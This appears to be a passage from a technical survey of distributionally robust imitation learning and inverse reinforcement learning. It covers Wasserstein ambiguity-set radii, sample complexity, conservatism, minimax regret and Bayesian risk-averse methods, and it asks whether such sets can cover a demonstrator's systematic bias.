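These radii assume independent trips, but one person's trips are rarely independent. Suppose the commuter repeats yesterday's route on 80% of mornings and otherwise chooses afresh, taking the short route 70% of the time. Her long-run share of short-route trips is still 70%, but trips k days apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. Together, these correlations make the variance of the observed share about nine times as large as it would be for independent trips.

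A thousand of her trips therefore carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. The formula gives a radius of 0.043 for 1,000 trips, but her trips require about 0.13. With the smaller radius, the set contains her true share only about two thirds of the time, although its nominal confidence is 95%.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between the empirical and true distributions for Markov chains and other sequences whose dependence fades over time. They leave bounds on the probability of a large distance for such dependent data to later work. A learner can still get a radius from the bound on the average with Markov's inequality, but at 95% confidence that radius is 20 times the bound.

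The problem is worse if the learner will serve other people. Suppose half of all commuters always take the short route and half always take the long one. In a record of 1,000 trips by one commuter, the share of trips on the short route is either 0% or 100%. The set around that share has a radius of 0.043, so it never contains the population's share of 50%. Recording the same commuter for another year doesn't help, because the learner still has a sample of only one person.

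Even for the same person, P describes her behavior only under the conditions in which it was recorded. If she records only weekday trips, or an instructor records only difficult maneuvers, the certificate covers only further trips or maneuvers of that kind.

### Why trajectories need so much data

Full trajectories are much harder to cover than a choice between two routes. Most of the early Wasserstein guarantees rest on a bound by Fournier and Guillin. In the form that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use, for ε up to 1, it is

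Pr(W(P, P̂) ≥ ε) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ · n · ε^max(m, 2))

where m is the number of coordinates in one observation. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how rare extreme values are. The bound requires extreme values to be exponentially rare, which is always true if the observations stay in a bounded region. Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives, once n is large enough,

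ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(m, 2))

Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one coordinate, as in the Hoeffding formula, and 2ᵐ times as much with m coordinates when m is greater than two. A trajectory with ten steps and two state variables has 20 coordinates, so halving the radius takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much data. A learner with 100 recorded drives would need about 100 million drives to do so.

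Fournier and Guillin use a uniform distribution on a cube to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. If we divide the cube into about as many small cells as there are observations, a large share of the cells will be empty by chance. Part of the probability in each empty cell then has to be moved a distance comparable to the cell's width to reach the nearest observation. With 20 coordinates, cutting each one in half produces about a million cells, so with a million observations the cells are still half as wide as the cube.

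The rate is much faster for some distributions. If P has only two possible outcomes, the average distance shrinks as 1/√n no matter how many coordinates describe each outcome, because the only unknown is how often each one occurs. Real drives probably fall in between, since a car's ten positions cannot vary independently. But a learner would have to know this structure in advance to justify a smaller radius.

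The same rate appears in inverse optimization, where Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues count the coordinates of both the signal and the response in their guarantee. If a shopper sees ten prices and chooses ten quantities, there are again 20 coordinates.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) extends the argument to Markov decision processes whose dynamics vary between episodes. Here m is the number of states times the number of actions, or 40 with 10 states and 4 actions. With too few samples, the ball becomes the whole uncertainty set and the data no longer matter.

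The radius formula also seems to use the wrong sample size. The center of the ball has one point per episode, the dynamics estimated from that episode, but n in the formula is the number of transitions out of a state. With ten episodes of 150 such transitions each, n is 1,500 instead of 10. In 40 dimensions this makes the radius only 12% smaller, because extra data reduces it very little.

### Settling for less than coverage

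The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that having P inside the ball is sufficient but not necessary for the certificate to hold, and that the smallest radius with a valid certificate often shrinks much faster than the formula suggests.

For a single candidate reward and a loss whose worst case is exactly the empirical loss plus εL, the certificate is valid if εL is at least the amount by which the true expected loss exceeds the empirical loss. This excess is typically about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. A radius of two or three times σ/(L√n) is therefore enough, whatever the number of coordinates. P may be far outside the ball, but some distribution inside it has an expected loss at least as high as P's.

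A learner that chooses among many rewards needs this to hold for all of them, which is harder to prove. Gao (2020) reports in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Blanchet and coauthors instead required the ball to contain some distribution whose best decision is also best under P. Their radius shrinks as 1/√n, but the result holds only in the limit of large samples. Gao proved a guarantee for finite samples with a radius of about the same order, but had to add a small term of order 1/n to the certificate.

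*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the extra term for general classes of models and showed that the guarantee can also cover some shifts between training and use. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) dropped several of the remaining assumptions, such as that losses are differentiable. It still requires the set of possible observations and the class of losses to be compact (roughly, bounded).

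In these results the number of coordinates no longer determines the rate, but the complexity of the reward model still matters. For a typical model, the complexity term in Le and Malick's radius grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is smaller for a linear reward with five weights than for a neural network.

The constants are also very large. If we set every quantity in Le and Malick's formula to 1 and require 95% confidence, the theorem applies only to samples larger than about 2.6 million. The theorem establishes the right rate, but nobody could use it to choose a radius for ten recorded drives.

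Le and Malick also identify a critical radius, beyond which the guarantee becomes useless. To define it, they take, for each candidate, the average distance that the probability in P would have to move for every observation to have the highest possible loss. The critical radius is the smallest of these distances. Once the radius exceeds it by a small margin, the worst-case loss of at least one candidate is probably the maximum loss, regardless of the data.

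A ball that contains P gives valid bounds for every loss, including one the designer chooses later. The smaller balls, which give up coverage, are guaranteed to give valid bounds only for the class of losses in the theorem. If a designer trains a driving policy on imitation loss and later uses the same ball to bound the probability of a collision, only a ball with coverage guarantees a valid bound.

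Russel and Petrik apply a similar idea to uncertain dynamics. Their set only has to contain transition probabilities that are at least as bad as the true ones for the relevant value functions. They also replace Hoeffding's inequality with a Bayesian posterior, so the guarantee depends on the prior. In a test on managing an invasive species, their estimates of the return were almost twice as tight as those from a Bayesian confidence region. None of the robust methods overestimated the return, even though the 95% target allowed some errors, so the sets were still larger than necessary.

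Dong and Zeng prove a different kind of guarantee, for a fixed radius. They compare the learned parameters with the ones that would minimize the worst-case loss around P itself, and show that the gap in worst-case loss shrinks as 1/√n. The bound is the same at every radius, so it cannot be used to choose one. They also note that ordinary estimation, with a radius of zero, converges at the same rate, so the bound does not show that robustness improves the estimate.

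### Radii in practice

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula to set the radius. The ball it gives contains P more often than the stated confidence requires, the certificate can be valid even when the ball does not contain P, and the formula uses only the sample size from the data. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead.

Cross-validation fits the model on part of the data with several radii and keeps the radius that performs best on the rest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested this on simulated investors choosing among ten assets. As the radius grew, performance on new data improved until the radius reached a certain size, then got worse. Near that size, the share of data sets with a valid certificate rose sharply toward 100%, so a radius tuned for performance can leave the certificate unreliable.

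To target reliability directly, they used bootstrapping. They drew 50 new samples from the data with replacement, each of which left out about a third of the observations. They chose the smallest radius for which the certificate was at least as high as the loss on the left-out observations in 90% of the samples. The resulting certificates were valid noticeably more often than 90% of the time. The radii from all these methods shrank at a rate of about 1/√n, so a hundred times more data makes the radius about ten times smaller, compared with only 1.6 times smaller under the coverage formula for ten assets.

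Both methods need a loss that the learner can measure on held-out demonstrations. Imitation loss and suboptimality qualify, but regret does not. The split also has to match the intended use. If the learner will be used for new drivers, the held-out set should contain all the trips of certain drivers, since holding out some of each driver's trips only tests how well the learner predicts drivers it was trained on.

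Many imitation and IRL experiments use a constant radius instead, such as Snow and Krishnamurthy's 0.2. Viano and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues compared several settings using the true reward. That is a reasonable way to find out what a method can do, but it can't be used to choose a setting in practice, because a learner that has to infer the reward from demonstrations can't measure the true one.

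A radius can also come from outside the demonstrations, like the controller's certificate that motivates the ball of Aboudonia and Hovakimyan.

### From feature error to value error

A bound on imitation loss does not directly say how much reward the learner will collect. If the true reward is linear in the features, a bound on feature mismatch does. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both rely on this link. With the mismatch measured feature by feature, the bound is

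|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) · (largest gap in any of the k features)

The learner knows only the recorded averages μ̂, so the gap has two parts: the distance from the learner's feature expectations to μ̂, which the learner can calculate, and the distance from μ̂ to μ_E, which is sampling error. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each feature and adding up the probabilities of error shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the sampling error in every feature is at most

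(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(ln(2k/β) / (2n))

With 10 features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and 100 independent trajectories, this is 1.73. If the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, and a learner that matches the recorded averages exactly gets a return within 1.73 of the demonstrator's. With 10,000 trajectories, the margin is 0.17. Using 100 features instead of 10 with 100 trajectories increases the margin only from 1.73 to 2.04. The length of the trajectories hardly matters, because the learner has to allow for error in only k averages, not in the whole distribution of trajectories.

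The same margin can be the tolerance of a moment set, which then contains the demonstrator's policy with probability at least 95%. But the learner in the game of Bashiri and colleagues does not have to match the averages, so the game's certificate limits only the imitation loss. In the three-route game, the learner and the driver choose different routes on at most 53.3% of trips. A mismatch changes the cost by at most 2, so their average costs differ by at most 1.07, and the actual difference is 0.27.

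This step relies on the reward being linear. If the true reward differs from w · φ by up to η at each step, each policy's return can be off by up to η/(1 − γ), and the bound grows by twice that. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows by 1, and more demonstrations do not reduce this extra error.

Even when the reward is linear, the bound is relative to the demonstrator's actual behavior. The commuter's true reward favors the long route by 0.85, and she loses 0.59 per trip compared with always taking it. A learner that copies the observed share from 10,000 independent trips loses the same amount, within about 0.01, even though every premise of the guarantee holds. A learner that plans with the inferred reward always takes the short route. Its feature gap is 0.3, so the bound allows its return to be as much as 0.25 below hers, and its return is lower by that full amount.

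## How conservative worst-case learning is

A wider ambiguity set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but it also makes the learner prepare for cases that will probably never occur. A designer can usefully measure this conservatism in two ways. The first is the extra loss of the robust policy under the nominal distribution, compared with the best policy for that distribution, which the designer can calculate from the record. The second is the gap between the loss the certificate allows and the loss the learner actually incurs, which requires new data. *Regret and Conservatism of Distributionally Robust Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) similarly distinguishes a controller's conservatism from the performance it loses because the true distribution is unknown.

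### The coin-flip threshold

Suppose a learner takes the short route with probability q, and the commuter takes it on a share p of trips. Under 0-1 loss, the expected loss is the chance that they choose different routes:

p + q(1 − 2p)

The observed share is 0.7, and the adversary can choose any share p within ε of it. When ε is below 0.2, every share in the set is above one half, so raising q always lowers the loss. The learner therefore always takes the short route, and its worst-case loss is 0.3 + ε.

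Once ε exceeds 0.2, the set contains shares on both sides of one half. The adversary picks a share below one half if the learner favors the short route and above one half if it favors the long route. Only q = 1/2 gives the adversary nothing to exploit, so the learner flips a coin and has a loss of 0.5 whatever the commuter does. The data no longer affect the learner's choice, since with a tolerance of 0.3, an observed share of 60% or 75% would lead to the same coin flip.

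The change is abrupt because the loss is linear in q. When ε is just below 0.2, the short route's tiny worst-case advantage is enough to make q = 1 the best choice. At exactly 0.2, every q between 1/2 and 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.5. The certificate therefore rises smoothly to 0.5 while the policy jumps. With logarithmic loss, which is curved, the learner approaches an even split gradually. With 0-1 loss and the Hoeffding radius, the 47th trip switches the learner from a coin flip to always choosing the short route.

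The two measures of conservatism move in opposite directions at this jump. Under the nominal distribution, robustness adds no loss below the threshold and adds 0.2 above it. But if the true share is 70%, the gap between the certified and realized loss is ε below the threshold and zero above it. The coin flip gets a perfect score on this second measure, so a tight certificate is not evidence that a policy is useful.

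### Adversaries that could not exist

Some caution comes from worst cases that no real person or environment could produce. If a set is defined only by the commuter's share of short-route trips, the worst case is that she chooses independently each morning. But if she repeats yesterday's route on 80% of mornings and otherwise chooses afresh, a learner that copies yesterday's route is wrong on only 8% of trips. In an example about rewards from Brown and colleagues, a robot refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

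With uncertain dynamics, the excess can be large. Suppose a car stays in its lane under the recorded dynamics and would return from the shoulder in one step. If the adversary can change each transition probability by up to 1% and γ = 0.9, it can put at most 0.9% of the discounted visits on the shoulder. A ball of state visits wide enough to cover all such dynamics has a radius of 9%, so an adversary that chooses the visits directly can put ten times as many there.

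The flow constraint in BE-DROIL is meant to exclude impossible visits, but it does not help in this example. It requires only that *some* dynamics could produce the visits, even if those dynamics are far from the recorded ones. The adversary can make the car slide onto the shoulder on about 1.1% of its steps in the lane and never return. This satisfies the flow constraint, fits within the 10% radius for transitions, and again puts 9% of the visits on the shoulder. A separate limit on each transition would exclude it, but imposing that limit requires knowing the recorded dynamics, which an offline learner has to estimate.

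### A separate worst case in every state

*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* and the work of Agrawal and colleagues both use sets of dynamics that let the adversary choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. Real changes often have a common cause. For example, a wind that slows a cyclist on the way out helps on the way back, but this adversary can create a headwind in both directions.

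Independent errors also tend to cancel. Suppose a route has 100 junctions, each with an independent error in its estimated delay with a standard deviation of 1 second. The total then has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. An adversary that can add two standard deviations at every junction adds 200 seconds, while two standard deviations of the total is 20 seconds. Constraining the errors jointly across junctions would remove most of this excess, but the game would no longer split into one small problem per state and action, and that split makes it fast to solve.

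### When the radius covers everything

BE-DROIL's occupancy radius is κ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in its experiments, κ = 0.01 gives a radius of 1, which excludes nothing.

Part of the problem is a loose calculation. The bound adds κ at every step, as if two runs that had already separated could separate again. The chance that they separate within t + 1 transitions is at most 1 − (1 − κ)ᵗ⁺¹, and averaging this over time gives a smaller radius:

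κ / (1 − γ(1 − κ))

For the same numbers, this is 0.50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) reports that a standard bound on how errors in the dynamics affect value also becomes vacuous at large discount factors, and derives the tightest possible version.

A radius of 0.50 is still very wide, but a better proof would not reduce it much. If a car has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into a ditch and never gets out, it does spend half of its discounted time there. A designer who wants a smaller set has to use knowledge of the environment to rule out such accidents.

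Another approach is to increase the radius gradually during training. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained with a small fixed radius failed when conditions changed, while those trained with a large one were too cautious. Their method, which assumes a known reward, starts with a small KL radius and adjusts it using the multiplier β on the KL constraint. As the radius grows, the robust value falls at a rate of γ/(1 − γ) times the average β, so when β is high, increasing the radius further would sharply lower the value. The method's average returns under changed conditions were 24.1% higher than those from fixed or simpler schedules.

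As written, the update rule settles below the target radius whenever β is positive, so some of the gain may come from the final policy facing a weaker adversary, not only from smoother training.

### Minimax regret

Minimax loss favors policies that do well when conditions are bad, even if every policy does badly then. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for the same distribution:

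minimize over x the largest value, over P in 𝒫, of { E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] − min over y of E_P[ℓ(y, Z)] }

In the two-route example, the regret is (2p − 1)(1 − q) if the commuter's share p is above one half and (1 − 2p)q if it is below. With a tolerance of 0.3, p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so the worst regrets are 1 − q and 0.2q, which are equal at q = 0.83. The learner still mostly takes the short route, because it would lose much more by avoiding the short route if she always takes it than by taking the short route if she slightly prefers the other one.

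| Tolerance | Short-route share, minimax loss | Loss at p = 0.7 | Short-route share, minimax regret | Loss at p = 0.7 | Worst-case loss, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.50 | 83% | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 0.43 (10 trips) | 50% | 0.50 | 68% | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The jump disappears, and even ten trips affect the policy, but the worst-case loss is higher than the 0.50 that a coin flip guarantees.

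Minimax regret does not always sacrifice less performance under the nominal distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) considers a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the 2-Wasserstein ball has a radius of 10. The expected profits below follow from that normal distribution, and the other figures come from the paper.

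| Method | Order | Expected profit | Worst-case profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimation | 116.60 | 187.9 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Minimax loss | 111.54 | 187.6 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 187.4 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Minimax loss improves the worst-case profit by only 0.21 and increases the largest regret by 2.75. Minimax regret roughly halves the largest regret but has the lowest expected profit of the three methods. Its order is larger than the ordinary method's because an unsold paper costs much less than a missed sale.

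In this example the minimax-regret order also grows with the radius. Critics object that a method should not produce more optimistic decisions as uncertainty increases. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether the order grows or shrinks should depend on the payoffs, and that when papers are expensive, their method's order can shrink as the radius grows. Their reply seems right for a newsvendor who cares about missed sales, but not for one who would go bankrupt after a bad week.

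Computation is a bigger obstacle. Evaluating the worst-case regret is NP-hard even for piecewise linear losses, although the corresponding minimax-loss problem is tractable. Fiechtner and Blanchet offer a convex approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to the radius. There may be little reason to use the regret-based approach for smooth losses with a unique best decision, because its decision approaches the ordinary one faster than in proportion to the radius as the radius shrinks. For strictly convex quadratic losses, the two decisions are identical at every radius, provided the Wasserstein distance is of order 2 or higher and decisions and outcomes are unconstrained.

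### Regret over candidate rewards

*PAGAR* (2023) applies the same idea to IRL, with an adversary that chooses the reward r from a set of candidates:

minimize over π the largest value, over r in the set, of [largest value over π′ of U_r(π′)] − U_r(π)

where U_r(π) is the expected return of π under r. A major advantage is that regret ignores differences between rewards that behavior cannot reveal. Suppose one candidate gives the short route 0.85 and the long route 0, and the other gives them 0 and 0.85. Maximizing the worst-case return leads to a coin flip. Now subtract 0.85 from both routes in the second candidate, which predicts exactly the same choices as before. The worst-case return is now best if the learner always takes the long route. Minimax regret gives a coin flip both times.

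That coin flip also shows that a wide set can still do harm when the learner minimizes regret. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which the minimax-regret policy reaches an acceptable return for every candidate reward that fits the task. Roughly, some policy must imitate the demonstrator closely enough that the remaining error is smaller than the difference between the best return and the lowest acceptable one. This guarantee is useful for tasks that accept returns well below the best, but offers little when only near-optimal behavior is good enough.

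### Trading the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues avoid choosing a hard boundary between included and excluded rewards. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), starts from a posterior distribution over rewards, which combines prior beliefs with the demonstrations. It then solves

maximize over π: λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is a reward drawn from the posterior, and ψ is either the policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α fraction of rewards, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95. Setting λ = 1 gives the best average performance, while setting λ = 0 optimizes only the average over that worst fraction.

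This is also a distributionally robust problem. The objective equals the lowest average that an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each reward by a factor between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α). With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, the factor ranges from 0.5 to 10.5, so the adversary cannot ignore the likely rewards. Each sampled reward assigns values to all states together, so the adversary cannot choose a separate worst case for each state.

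For a list of sampled rewards, CVaR has a convenient form:

CVaR_α = largest value over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / (1 − α) }

Since ψ is linear in the occupancy measure, the whole problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In the first test, a factory could replace parts at a known typical cost or leave machines to age, which was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The test used 2,000 rewards sampled from a prior and no demonstrations. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced parts. The policy with λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in middle-aged machines and always did in the oldest ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved the return in the worst 1% of cases.

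The second test used a single demonstration in a small grid. The demonstration showed a preference for white cells over red ones, but not how bad red cells were. BROIL beat both maximum entropy IRL and a fully adversarial learner on average and in the tail. The adversarial learner avoided every red cell but did not always finish quickly, because it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals. However, Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimizes, which gives BROIL an advantage.

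*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. In one task, a simulated robot learned to collect trash after training on three pairs of ranked demonstrations. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode, while the best of five other methods collected 3.4. It spent 0.1 steps in the forbidden area, while the other methods spent at least 1.2. Hedging improved average performance here because the posterior's average reward was misleading, giving about as much weight to staying in the safe area as to collecting trash.

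The results used the best λ for each task, 0.8 for trash collection and 0.3 for a boxing game, so a user without access to the true reward would have to guess λ. Optimizing only for the tail (λ = 0) can also produce a worse policy. In a navigation task, it did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail, because training became unstable when it depended on only a few of the sampled rewards.

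The quality of the posterior also matters. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared policies that maximize the average return with policies that maximize the worst 10% of returns, on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five short demonstrations each. The three posteriors they used were samples from ValueWalk, a slow but accurate method; QVIRL, their own faster approximation; and AVRIL, an older, overconfident approximation. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns show how every policy performs on the ValueWalk posterior.

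| Posterior used for training | Objective | True return | Average return | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, caution lowers the average return by 4.4 points and raises the return in the tail by 2.2. With QVIRL, it lowers the average by 16.8 points and raises the tail by 0.7, which is less than the standard error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less well than its mean. They also say that caution lowered the average return for all methods, but in their own figures it raised AVRIL's.

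The policy that is optimal for the true reward averages only 64.0 on the ValueWalk posterior and scores −4.1 in the worst 10%, so a learner that optimizes the tail would reject it. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and this policy crosses cells that are risky under the posterior because nobody demonstrated them.

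## Whether a set sized for sampling error covers systematic bias

Being conservative is worthwhile only if the ambiguity set contains the right distribution. When the demonstrator is biased, that could mean the policy she actually follows or the one she would follow with the same reward but no bias. The commuter takes the short route on 70% of trips, but without the bias she would take it on 30%.

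### Two targets of coverage

The coverage argument assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution, and those draws come from the demonstrator's actual policy. A radius calculated from the number of draws reflects how far the demonstrations may be from that policy, and would be the same regardless of the size of the demonstrator's bias.

This is all a learner needs to predict her trips. To infer her reward, it has to work backward from her choices, which gives the right answer only if it starts from the unbiased policy or uses a rule that describes the bias correctly. For instance, if its rule correctly specified that the smell of bread adds 1.69 to the appeal of the short route, it could subtract 1.69 from the inferred 0.85 and get the true difference of −0.85. This would take enough trips to estimate the 70%, but no ambiguity set.

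*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) similarly distinguishes two uses of IRL. In imitation learning, the inferred reward is only a tool, so it need not match the demonstrator's intentions. It does need to match them in preference learning, where a reward that reproduces her behavior perfectly can still fail.

### Protection that disappears after 12 trips

With Hoeffding's formula at 95% confidence, the radius for n trips is √(1.84/n). If the observed share is 70%, the set contains the unbiased share of 30% only while the radius is at least 0.4, which holds for up to 11 trips. From 47 trips on, the set also excludes an even split, and the learner begins to infer that she prefers the short route.

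Suppose the learner plans with the inferred reward and flips a coin when it infers no preference. Compared with always taking the long route, it loses 0.42 per trip for the first 46 trips and 0.85 per trip after that. Collecting more data has doubled its loss, even though the certificate for imitation loss can remain valid throughout.

The observed share will not be exactly 70% in every record. If her trips are independent, we can calculate how often the set contains each policy:

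| Trips | Radius | Chance of containing the actual share (70%) | Chance of containing the unbiased share (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 99.8% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 99.9% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

So a small sample offers some protection against bias, but only by accident, and a tighter bound on sampling error removes that protection at a smaller sample size. With the normal approximation, the set excludes the unbiased share at 6 or more trips and an even split at 21 or more.

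Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for a learner that chooses the environments in which the demonstrator performs a task. Their bound on the learner's loss combines a sampling error term, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, with the demonstrator's own loss from her mistake. Of the latter, they write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

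By the same result, if the demonstrator's mistake barely hurts her own performance, it also barely hurts the learner's, even in other environments. A wrong guess about how random her choices are adds an error that grows only with the square of the mismatch, so a small misjudgment does almost no harm.

The proof covers only tiny biases, however. It assumes that the demonstrator acts on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment, and it limits the gap between that reward's weights and the true ones. In the paper's experiments, which use 100 steps per trajectory and an inverse temperature β of 20, the gap can be at most about 5 millionths for weight vectors of length up to 1. Even for a single decision with β = 1, the limit would be 0.5. The commuter's gap is 1.69, so the theorem does not cover her example, although it has the same two kinds of error.

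Her bias could also change during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modeling human suboptimality assume a policy that stays fixed over time. If the commuter gradually breaks her bakery habit, and her share falls steadily from 70% to 30% over a year, the pooled record will show about 50%. As trips accumulate, the set narrows around a policy that she followed only briefly, near the middle of the year.

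### Feature matching reproduces the bias

An exact moment set has no radius to shrink, and it contains only policies with the demonstrator's actual feature expectations. It therefore includes the unbiased policy only if the bias leaves those expectations unchanged. If the reward is linear in the features, such a bias doesn't affect her return, so the set excludes the unbiased policy whenever the bias lowers her return.

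Bashiri and colleagues do not require the demonstrator to be optimal, so their adversary has to reproduce her mistakes on average.

Suppose the driver who pays 0.6 per trip on average would pay only 0.3 if she found the toll roads less tempting. Every policy available to the adversary costs 0.6. Under 0-1 loss, an average of 0.3 would give a weight of −1 on cost, but the observed average gives −1/3. Maximum entropy IRL would infer −1.34 from her unbiased behavior but infers −0.64 from her actual behavior. Both methods greatly underestimate how much she minds paying.

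If the tolerance around the observed average is widened to 0.3, the set contains her unbiased policy. The adversary instead picks the highest average cost allowed, here 0.9, as it did with the narrower tolerance, and the weight stays at −1/3. Coverage guarantees that the learner's choices differ from her unbiased ones on at most 63% of trips, but it doesn't correct the inferred reward.

### Choosing a wider set

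For some methods, no radius is large enough to cover plausible biases as well as sampling error. In BE-DROIL, DRBC and the method of Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, the learner's target is the demonstrator's own policy everywhere in the set, so a larger set only makes the learner copy her bias in more situations.

A ball around the recorded choices can contain the unbiased policy, but the robust estimate for the commuter always comes from the share in the ball closest to an even split. The table gives the result for three possible biases, each with a radius just large enough to cover it. The observed share is 70% in every row, so the ordinary estimate of Δ is always 0.85.

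| Unbiased share | True Δ | Radius | Robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the bias exaggerates a real preference, the ball can correct it exactly. If the bias hides part of the preference, the ball makes the error worse. If the bias reverses the preference, the ball can at best make the learner indifferent. The radius represents only the size of the bias, and the learner would also need to know its direction.

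A learner that is indifferent between the routes still does better than one that is confident in the wrong route. A coin flip loses 0.42 per trip whether the commuter is biased or not, while trusting the record loses 0.85 if she is biased and nothing if she isn't. But the coin flip is only useful as protection against the worst case. If the designer thinks the bias is less likely than not, trusting the record has a lower expected loss, and if the designer thinks it is more likely than not, the learner should take the long route.

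### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine whether a slightly wrong model of human behavior leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They prove one result against this and one in its favor, using KL divergence to compare the policy the learner assumes with the one the demonstrator follows.

The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any recorded data and any assumed model, the proof constructs a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but the squared distance between its true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible between two rewards.

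The method is to change the demonstrator's policy only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the reward favors low or high numbers. The learner sees one action near 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But only when θ is near 0, this demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny interval around that action. The interval is so narrow that the changed policy is almost identical to the original, yet the recorded action is now more likely when θ is near 0 than when it is near 1.

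Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, and they seem right. The construction tailors the bias to data that the learner has already collected. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this demonstrator, but the intervals are so narrow that she would almost never produce an action in them.

Their positive result requires the log-likelihood of the choices to be strongly concave in the reward weights, which means that it curves downward at a rate of at least c everywhere. They require this for both the assumed and the actual policy. With unlimited data, a short argument needs it only for the assumed one:

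1. Let D be the KL divergence of the demonstrator's policy from the policy that the model predicts for her true reward w\*. The model's average logarithmic loss at w\* exceeds the lowest loss that any model could achieve by exactly D.
2. The inferred weights ŵ minimize the model's loss, so moving from ŵ to w\* cannot raise the loss by more than D.
3. Because of the curvature, this move raises the loss by at least (c/2) · ‖ŵ − w\*‖².

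Combining the last two steps gives

‖ŵ − w\*‖² ≤ 2D / c

As the human model improves, D shrinks, and so does the largest possible error in the reward. The bound that Hong and colleagues describe as linear is on the squared error, so halving D reduces the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

For the commuter, D is 0.34 and the curvature between the true and inferred rewards is at least 0.21, so the theorem limits the error to at most 1.80. The actual error is 1.69, so the bound holds and is fairly tight, but it allows the wrong sign because her bias is large. The theorem would guarantee the right sign if the bakery raised her share of short-route trips from 30% to no more than about 48%.

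The constant also matters. With two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), which falls to about 0.01 when the model expects one option 99% of the time, so the same D allows a squared error about 20 times as large. The assumption can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of rewards, and the likelihood has two peaks.

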